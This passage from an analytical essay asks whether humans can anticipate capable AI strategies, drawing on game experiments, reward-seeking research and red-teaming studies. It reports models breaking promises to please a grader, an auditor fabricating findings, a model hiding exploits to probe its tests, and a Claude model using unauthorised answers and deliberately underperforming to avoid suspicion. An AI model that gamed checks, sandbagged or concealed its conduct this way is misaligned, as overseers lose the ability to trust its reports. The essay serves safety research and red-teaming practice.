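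*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied this kind of game with 234 people, most of whom played against GPT-5.2. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. Each person played seven matches.

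When they could not chat, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of them followed a strategy of always defecting. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least 98% of these matches and then mostly copied the other player's previous choice. A person who always cooperates with such a partner earns 150 points in an average match, while one who always defects earns 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four).

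Defecting would make sense only for someone who strongly doubted that the AI would cooperate. Suppose the AI either plays as GPT-5.2 did, with probability *p*, or always defects. A person who opens by cooperating and then copies the AI earns 150 points in the first case and 68 in the second. One who always defects earns 105 or 85. Cooperating pays at least as well when

150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 17/62 ≈ 0.27.

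The people who always defected evidently either expected the AI to cooperate much less than it would have, or did not foresee that it would respond to their defection. Some people seem to have learned over the session, because mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three matches to 52% in the last three.

A single chat before the first round raised people's cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round did not raise it further. The AI almost always cooperated in the first round even without the chat, so the chat mainly changed what people did, perhaps by showing them what the AI intended.

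People who chatted before every round cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person. This is weak evidence that they trusted the AI more, because the gap was not statistically significant in the last three matches, and the two groups played at different universities and had different amounts of time to chat.

People can also predict an AI's cooperation correctly and take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas and similar games with a person or an AI. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, people expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they cooperated less with it and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Cooperating less earns more money in a one-shot game, but it loses money over many rounds with a partner that reciprocates,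 as GPT-5.2 did.

Some AI partners are less cooperative. Normann, Werner and their co-authors (2026) studied algorithms that learn by trial and error which choices earn the most. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these algorithms tended to cooperate less than people did, particularly when cooperation was risky. Someone who knows only that her partner is "an AI" can't tell whether it will almost certainly cooperate in the first round, as GPT-5.2 does, or defect more often, as these algorithms do.

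## How far can people anticipate the strategies of a more capable AI system?

The students in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a table of payoffs and a short list of actions, and they had read that the computers would try to earn as much as possible. Someone trying to anticipate an AI system in ordinary use has to find all this out. The laboratory results carry over only if the system pursues a definite goal, the forecaster knows that goal and the available options, and the system is good at finding the best option. Even then, the forecaster has to work out which option is best, and most of the students couldn't do that when it took several steps.

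These conditions can fail separately. A chess program has one goal and a few dozen legal moves, so forecasters fail only because they can't calculate the best move as well as it does. A language model operating a computer may have no single goal, and nobody can list everything it might type.

### Is there a goal to reason from?

The best-studied candidate for a language model's goal is reward, which developers use in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader (often an automated test or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. If a model is a reward-seeker, it is useful for a forecaster to ask what would maximize reward.

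Watching a model in training doesn't show whether it has learned to seek reward or to do what its developers want, because the two look alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

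Both copies then did a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The models were snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The last two columns below, calculated from the rates of promise-breaking, show how often two simple forecasts would have been right, averaged over the two copies:

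| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | "It will do what the grader rewards" | "It will keep its promise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 58% right | 68% right |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 89% right | 52% right |

A forecaster who predicted the model's choices from what the grader rewarded would have done worse early in the run than one who always expected the model to keep its word. By late in the run, the forecaster using the grader's rewards would have been right almost nine times in ten.

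The experiment needed to set the grader's preference against another authority's. In preliminary trials, Højmark and colleagues taught models the preference of only one authority, and the models inferred that others wanted the same. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Because of such inferences, a model that serves its users could look like a reward-seeker if it were taught only one preference.

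The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, the leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed much less over training. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but uncertain on two other tests for some of the pairings.

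This result may not hold for every AI system, so a forecaster can't assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning is a reward-seeker. These snapshots had no safety training, and the tests all involved writing code or similar work. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That attempt was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter.

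Højmark and colleagues also had an advantage most forecasters lack, because they had themselves put the beliefs into the models. In another of their tests, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Elsewhere, models recognized such a conflict as a test and sided with users, because they expected the real graders to reward that. A desire for approval could explain both actions, so a forecaster needs to know who the model thinks is grading it to predict which one it will take.

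Reward may also describe the model's goal only approximately. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as seeking reward. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it only to keep its developers from modifying it. Both motives lead to the same forecast while the grader has power over the model. Once the grader loses that power, a model with the second motive has no reason to keep pleasing it. A forecast that worked throughout testing could therefore fail afterwards, even though the model's goal had not changed.

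### When training favors thinking about reward

A model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to work out when explicit reasoning about reward should spread anyway. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which a model reasons this way. Its average reward is

*p* × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − *p*) × (local skill),

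where the two skills are its average scores with and without such reasoning.

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, scoring 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. Reward-seeking scores higher, but it is so rare that training has little to reinforce. Training shifts the log-odds of reward-seeking and of each skill. The push on the log-odds of reward-seeking is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in skill, where *p* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward. This gives 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002. The push on the log-odds of local skill, meaning skill at the task without reasoning about reward, is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24, about 120 times as strong. If both respond equally to the same push, the model gets good at the task itself before reward-seeking can spread, and reward-seeking loses its advantage.

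A greater variety of tasks can favor reasoning about what the grader wants over task-specific tricks, because that reasoning may help with every task, while a trick that works on one may be useless on the next. If the reasoning carries over completely and the tricks don't carry over at all, 120 different tasks are enough to make the initial push toward reward-seeking equal to the push toward tricks. The rarer reward-seeking is to begin with, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become more common than the tricks.

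*Physics of RL* warns against taking its model's details seriously because the model makes several unrealistic assumptions, including that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Developers are training AI models on more and more kinds of work, so the reward question may become more useful for forecasting. This prediction describes a tendency, so a forecaster still has to test the particular AI model.

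*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast the effects of training without assuming that the model has a goal. The developers borrowed an equation from population genetics. In each batch of training, the log-odds of a behavior rise in proportion to its advantage, which is the number of standard deviations by which its average score exceeds that of the alternatives. They fitted the constant of proportionality to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs. Their predictions were more accurate when they accounted for both a behavior's starting frequency and its advantage.

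A behavior's starting frequency strongly affects how long training takes to make it common. Suppose the behavior's advantage adds 0.01 to its log-odds in every batch. A behavior that the model shows 1% of the time at first takes about 460 batches to reach 50%. One that starts at one time in 10,000 takes about 920. Two models trained with the same grader can therefore behave very differently when training stops, and someone who knows only what the grader rewards can't tell which model will show the behavior more often.

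Beam's developers used such predictions to reduce undesirable habits such as unnecessary formatting. Predicting an already visible habit is much easier than predicting a strategy nobody has seen. The method also requires access to the model before training and to the reward function, and people outside the company seldom have that access.

### Does the system find the best choice?

Training often makes models much better at choosing, but it still misses some good choices. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments in which a model could use a key, the familiar tool, or switch to a hammer, a less usual one. The key usually worked, but the evidence sometimes favored the hammer. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy, so a forecaster who assumed the trained model would choose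 optimally would often have been close.

The result was very different when the original model hardly ever tried the hammer. Training can't reward an action that the model doesn't take, and it keeps rewarding the key, so the probability of using the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. A model that used the hammer in 2% of games before training would use it in only 1–1.5% afterward. Someone who correctly worked out that the hammer was best, and therefore predicted that the model would use it, would be wrong in at least 98% of games.

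Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" for a related effect, in which what a model learns depends heavily on the strategies it starts with. A system can therefore make excellent choices in most situations but keep making the same poor choice in one that looks similar. A forecaster cannot tell from the payoffs where this will happen, and would have to know what the system tried during training or test it in that situation.

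### Options the designers did not list

A forecaster can know a system's goal, be right that it optimizes well, and still fail to consider the option it chooses. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues) describes a university class in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student used simulated evolution to develop a program that placed marks extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to expand their stored picture of the board to include the new mark, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. A forecaster who considered only squares where a mark could help build or block a line would not have predicted this move.

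Rosu and Wang (2026) met the same difficulty in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by its success on models with a planted behavior. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models with nothing planted in them. This worked much better, and the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

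In hindsight, both tricks follow easily from the first scoring methods. Someone who had asked how a lazy or dishonest investigator could get a high score might well have thought of them. It is harder to be sure that a list of possible strategies is complete, and if the list leaves out the optimizer's best option, the forecast will be wrong.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studies a more controlled version of the problem, using four games built with loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance for the model to tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. The experimenters already knew where the loopholes were, so the results don't show that the models found anything unforeseeable, but they do show that a forecaster shouldn't leave out an option merely because the instructions don't mention it.

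More capable models have found more elaborate ways to cheat on tasks. Højmark and colleagues describe two cases from 2026. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

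In the Claude case, even a forecaster who had thought of the stolen answers would have been wrong to predict that the model would get the highest possible score, because the model also took into account what a checker would infer from that score. Predicting this required one more step of reasoning about what one party thinks another is thinking, and most people failed at such extra steps in the ring games and hat puzzles.

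Yudkowsky could predict that he would lose to Kasparov without predicting the moves, and a developer may likewise predict that a model will pass its tests without knowing how. Unlike checkmate, which wins the game however the player found it, passing tests doesn't guarantee success, because a program can pass without doing what its users need. The developer can therefore correctly predict a high score and still know little about whether the work is any good.

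### Can grandmasters find AlphaZero's moves?

Everyone knows the goal and the legal moves in chess, so a forecaster only has to work out the best move. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nonetheless found, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, that many of the program's internal representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts.

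Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered, and searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the two. They kept the patterns that were characteristic of AlphaZero's games rather than human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

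In one of these positions, White has a strong attack on Black's king. Most players would continue it by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This slow plan relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but no other plan keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to find the best moves in such positions. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to some examples and tried again. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that all four did better after studying the solutions. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

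All four grandmasters in the study by Schut and colleagues got better at the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves, which suggests that people at the very top of a field can learn to anticipate some moves they would otherwise miss. But four people is a very small sample. If studying had made no difference and each player had been as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. The study compared the players with their own earlier results and had no control group, so practice with this kind of puzzle may account for part of the improvement. The grandmasters could also have learned simply to distrust the obvious attacking move, which would help on these puzzles without much understanding of AlphaZero's plans.

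The positions may also have been easier to learn from than AlphaZero's surprising moves in general, because Schut and colleagues had discarded patterns that another program could not learn. Outside chess, a forecaster will often have no collection of solved examples to study. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, had none in 2016 when he faced move 37 of his second game against DeepMind's AlphaGo. The move surprised him and the commentators and proved exceptionally strong.

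### What people infer from a model's answers

Most users of language models guess where a model will succeed from what they have seen it get right and wrong, rather than by working out the best answer themselves. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 kinds of task. The guesses were consistent enough for the researchers to predict, but the models' abilities did not follow the same patterns. A more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

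Stronger models sometimes left people worse off than weaker ones, especially when mistakes were costly. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $9, so that using a model pays only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A weak model fails visibly, so people don't use it for a certain kind of question. A stronger model answers 80% of those questions correctly. People see it solve problems that look harder, conclude that it must be reliable here too, and lose an average of $1 each time they use it. With the weak model they would have lost nothing, because they wouldn't have used it for these questions.

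GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models get far more of these questions right. But the mechanism depends on whether a model's remaining mistakes fall where people expect them, not on how good the model is. People usually expect someone who can do a hard task to manage an easier one of the same kind, but the order of difficulty may be different for a language model.

Researchers who work on these systems can also misjudge them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. This one case doesn't show how often experts are wrong, since an expected result would have attracted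 less attention. But failing to foresee a change in the model's general behavior is more serious than misjudging how well it would do on a certain kind of question.

### Too little cleverness, too much consistency

People can underestimate an AI system by assuming that it will consider only the options they thought of. The tic-tac-toe programmers did not expect moves millions of squares away, and chess players expect a strong attack to continue. Hedden and Zhang's subjects made a similar mistake in assuming that their opponent looked only one cell ahead. The risk of underestimating a system is greatest when developers have trained it heavily on a clear measure of success, because training gives it many chances to find a better strategy by chance and then reinforces that strategy.

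People can also overestimate an AI system by treating one clever act as proof that it is a rational optimizer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current systems routinely write the expected test results into their code or play down problems to score well, but describes this misbehavior as "still somewhat incoherent." Højmark and colleagues' results support that description. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases, so a forecaster who expected such an action every time would have been wrong most of the time.

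People who try not to underestimate a model can end up overestimating it, and the reverse also happens. Someone who has just seen a model fail at simple arithmetic may stop worrying about its strategies. Reading about the stolen answers may instead lead a person to expect an elaborate plan behind every odd result. Forecasters can avoid choosing between these views by giving probabilities, but they have to be clear about whether a forecast covers one attempt or many.

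Suppose a system uses a certain loophole in 1% of its attempts. Someone who predicts each time that it won't will be right 99% of the time, and could reasonably call the system harmless. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it uses the loophole at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and in 1,000 attempts it is practically certain. An uneven system can therefore fall well short of rational play on a typical day and still, over a month of heavy use, do something people would expect only from a very clever opponent.

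## What do the findings imply for human red-teaming?

Red-teaming combines two tasks. One is probing, in which a tester tries many inputs to see where a system fails. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "red-teaming" for all the common ways of probing AI systems for undesirable behavior. A tester doesn't have to predict anyone's choices to probe a system. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in reply to an ordinary question, she only has to ask the question and recognize the danger.

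The other task is to stand in for an adversary, either an outsider attacking the system or the AI system itself, if it pursued a goal its developers don't share. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats red-teaming mainly as a way to simulate an attacker. To find the worst an adversary could do, a tester has to work out its best attack, which means forecasting a rational optimizer.

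### A defender who commits first

The experiments closest to this second task use security games. A defender has too few guards to cover every target, so she decides how often to guard each one. An attacker watches the guards, then chooses where to strike. This is an example of what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling its security with a system based on such games.

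Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, a vault and an office. If the attacker robs the unguarded target, the defender loses 10 points if it is the vault and 2 if it is the office. The attacker only wants publicity, so he gains 5 points either way. If he meets the guard, neither side gains or loses anything.

If both sides chose at the same time, in equilibrium the defender would guard each target half the time, the attacker would pick the vault one time in six, and the defender would lose 1.67 points on average. She does better by publicly committing to guard the vault 51% of the time and the office 49%. An attacker who always makes the best choice then goes to the office, and she loses only 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 points on average.

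However, this defense relies on the attacker noticing a very small difference. The office is worth 2.55 points to him on average and the vault 2.45. If he misses the difference and picks the vault, the defender loses 4.90 points.

### People as attackers

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had 218 people play 2,960 games of this type. The subjects chose one of eight doors to attack while three guards protected them, and each point was worth 15 cents. They could see both sides' possible gains and losses at every door. Some subjects saw nothing of the guards beforehand, some watched them for 5 or 20 rounds, and some read the exact probability that each door would be guarded. The last group had nothing to forecast, because they only had to work out the average payoff for each door and pick the highest.

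The standard defense in these games is the best one against an optimal attacker. Pita and colleagues compared it with defenses that allow for people's tendencies to settle for a nearly optimal door and to assume that guards are spread more evenly than they are. In one set of payoffs, where attackers could see the exact probabilities, the standard defense should have gained 0.39 points per attack but lost 2.19. One of the defenses designed for people lost only 0.33. Even the defender's secure action, which makes no assumption about the attacker, would have lost at most 1.63.

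Only 12.5% of these subjects chose the door that the standard defense predicted, the same rate as random guessing among eight doors. This figure makes people look worse at the task than they were, because the standard defense leaves several doors almost equally good for the attacker and works as intended only if he picks the one that suits the defender. With these payoffs, an attacker could give up almost nothing and still leave the defender more than 4.5 points worse off.

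Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) later measured people's mistakes more directly in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, by estimating how strongly attackers responded to differences in expected payoff. Among online workers, an extra point of expected payoff made a target about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen, so they would pick the better of two targets a point apart 68% of the time. The 27 security experts, who were serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, would pick it 71% of the time.

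People also seem to have weighed the chance of capture, the prize and the penalty separately, when they should have multiplied each payoff by its probability. In the model that best described online workers, raising the chance of capture at a target by ten percentage points deterred them as much as cutting the prize by 2.7 points, regardless of how large the prize and penalty were. This model fitted the choices in 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for a model based on expected payoffs.

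Nguyen and colleagues built a defense around this pattern. Against the experts, it did better than the standard defense in all 22 sets of payoffs they tried, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. They had estimated the pattern from just 33 ordinary players, so it carried over to the experts surprisingly well. But the defense was less useful against experts than against online workers. They also compared it with one that only limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes. Against the workers, it was significantly better in 13 sets of payoffs and worse in one, but against the experts, it was better in only six and worse in three.

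### When a defense that suits people fails

A defense designed around people's mistakes can be a poor one against an attacker who doesn't make them. In the vault game, suppose people respond to payoffs as Nguyen and colleagues' online workers did. If the guard spends 75% of her time at the vault, about 87% of people will go to the office. The first two rows below compare this with the 51% defense. In the last two rows, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, 10 points at the vault and 2 at the office:

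| What the attacker wants | Time spent guarding the vault | Average loss to an optimal attacker | Average loss to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | 51% | 1.02 | 2.89 |
| Publicity | 75% | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| The most damage | 83% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| The most damage | 90% | 1.80 | 1.52 |

In both versions, a defender who tested the two defenses on people would choose the one that does worse against an optimal attacker. If the attacker wants publicity, her test at least gives a cautious estimate of her losses, because people sometimes rob the vault by mistake. If he wants to do the most damage, mistakes can only reduce her losses, so her test would show an average loss of 1.52 when an optimal attacker would cause a loss of 1.80.

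Pita and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. Against an optimal attacker, with the payoffs described above, the standard defense would gain 0.39 points, while a defense that allowed only for nearly-best choices would lose 0.36. What the attacker knows matters too. Against people who had not observed the guards at all, concentrating the guards on the few doors that people were likely to choose helped. In one set of payoffs, this turned an average loss of 1.46 into a gain of 0.7. But defenses this predictable did badly once subjects could see the probabilities.

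Defenses designed for people didn't always do better against people than the standard defense. With another set of payoffs, the standard defense did significantly better when subjects saw the exact probabilities. But Pita and colleagues later found a setting of their method that did slightly better than the standard defense.

### From small games to real tests

The argument that human red-teaming can miss the worst attacks has three premises:

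- Most people look only a step or two ahead in small games, even when they know that the opponent is rational.
- The best strategy against a real system sometimes takes more steps than that, or uses an option that nobody has listed.
- Testers have much the same limits as the people in the experiments.

If all three are true, testers will sometimes miss an attack that a better strategist would find. An optimal attacker could do at least as much damage as the testers' best attack, since he could copy it. If the testers find no attack, that minimum is zero, which gives no information about how much damage he could do.

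A test in which every attack fails does put an upper limit on the success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would have produced at least one success about 95% of the time. But this limit applies only to attempts drawn from the same mix, so it doesn't cover an attack that the testers would never have tried.

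The ring games and hat puzzles support the first premise well, at least for students. The second is harder to assess. Many serious faults involve no strategy, and an ordinary user can stumble on them. Looking several steps ahead matters most when the adversary adapts to whoever is checking, as the Claude model did when it submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion. Nobody knows what share of the serious risks are of this kind, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how often a test that finds no faults is misleading.

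### Why testers may do better than experimental subjects

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because testers are often experts. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, security experts earned more as attackers than online workers did in 34 of 44 games. But the difference was statistically significant in only nine of those games, the workers did significantly better in one other, and the experts were still far from optimal. The results of strong chess players in Race to 100 also show that expertise may not carry over to an unfamiliar problem.

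Testers can also work in groups, where only one of them needs to succeed, while experiments usually report average performance. Suppose each tester has an 18% chance of finding the best attack, the same as the share of Chen and colleagues' students who reached the highest order of rationality in both kinds of game. Then the chance that at least one of ten testers finds it is 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%. This assumes they search independently. Ten testers may do little better than one if they share a blind spot because they trained together or read the same list of known attacks.

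Feedback may be the testers' biggest advantage. A subject in a security game attacks once, but a tester can usually try something, see what happens and try again, so she can find an attack she could not have predicted. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to break into 30 protected language models on a practice site. Only 2% of the attempts worked, but a person who took on a challenge eventually solved it 49% of the time.

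Trial and error works less well when a success is hard to recognize. The practice site confirmed each success automatically, but a tester gets no such signal when a model quietly does slightly worse work than it could. Trial and error also requires the system to behave the same way in tests as in use, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

### People and automated testers

Software can try far more attacks than a person can. In Mulla and colleagues' data, people who used any automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Those who automated everything solved 76.9%, and those who combined automation with manual work solved 63.1%. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic searching. In some challenges that required a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those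 who succeeded with automation.

These figures probably exaggerate what automation itself contributes. People chose their own methods, and anyone who goes to the trouble of writing a program for a challenge is likely to be more skilled or more determined than average. Only about 5% of the cases involved automation. Mulla and colleagues also inferred who was using it, partly from the number of attempts, and counted any session of more than 1,000 as automated. The comparison therefore partly measures persistence. (The authors work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the site.)

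Success rates are generally hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some researchers count the share of single attempts that succeed, while others make many attempts at each goal and count a success if any of them works. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. On the practice site, the first method gives 2% and the second gives 49% for the same people and models.

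More attempts also don't guarantee a wider search, since a program that produces thousands of variations on one idea may miss everything else. Automated testers can also develop faults of their own, as when Rosu and Wang's first auditor manufactured findings. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should add to human judgment, partly because there is still no standard measure of whether red-teaming has succeeded. It also warns against automating in ways that leave people fewer chances to build expertise.

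### What a risk assessment can rule out

Developers now combine such tests with other evidence in written arguments that their models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones and its tests of their behavior. It also argues that the models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret.

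In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

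Their reasoning fits the evidence from games. A tester who shows that an adversary can't carry out any seriously harmful plan doesn't need to predict which plan it would choose. If the adversary is capable of carrying one out, the tester has to argue that it wouldn't want to or that somebody would stop it, and failing to find a harmful plan is weak evidence for either claim. An argument from limited capabilities also must be remade for each stronger model. Anthropic acknowledges, among the report's limitations, that its models may be better at acting in secret than it believes and that their abilities could change suddenly with scale.

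Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the reviewers say the company made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

### Better practice

When a problem is small enough to write down, testers should calculate the best attack rather than ask people to guess it. In Pita and colleagues' game, this takes eight short sums, and most subjects would have done better with a calculator. Some decisions in real systems are about this small, such as how often to check each of several kinds of work. The defender can then choose a defense knowing how much it would lose to both an optimal attacker and human attackers. The calculation covers only the listed options, so people still have to look for missing ones.

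For larger problems, a team can teach its testers to look ahead. A short lesson in backward induction brought Johnson and colleagues' bargainers almost exactly to the equilibrium offer. Testers could likewise start from the adversary's final goal, work back to the first step it would have to take, and ask at each step what a checker who saw it would conclude. Nobody in these studies tried such training on red-teamers, and practice in one game helped only partly in the next, so a team should check whether the training works.

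A team can check this by having testers write down forecasts before each test. It can score the forecasts with the quadratic rule described earlier, and the best average over many tests shows who understands the system best. The forecasts should include a probability for "something not on our list." If testers usually put this at 5% and it happens in four out of twenty tests, they are badly underestimating how often they overlook something, and their confidence after a test that finds no problems deserves less weight.

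Scores from past tests are a guide only to similar situations. A team with an excellent record on one model may misjudge a more capable one. Suddenly worse scores would be a useful warning that this has happened.

Finally, a red team should report what it covered as well as what it found. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and what resources and information the attacker has. Readers also need to know how many attempts the team made at each goal and whether it counted single attempts or the best of many. The report should name the kinds of attack the team thought of but didn't have time to try, so that the next team can start there.
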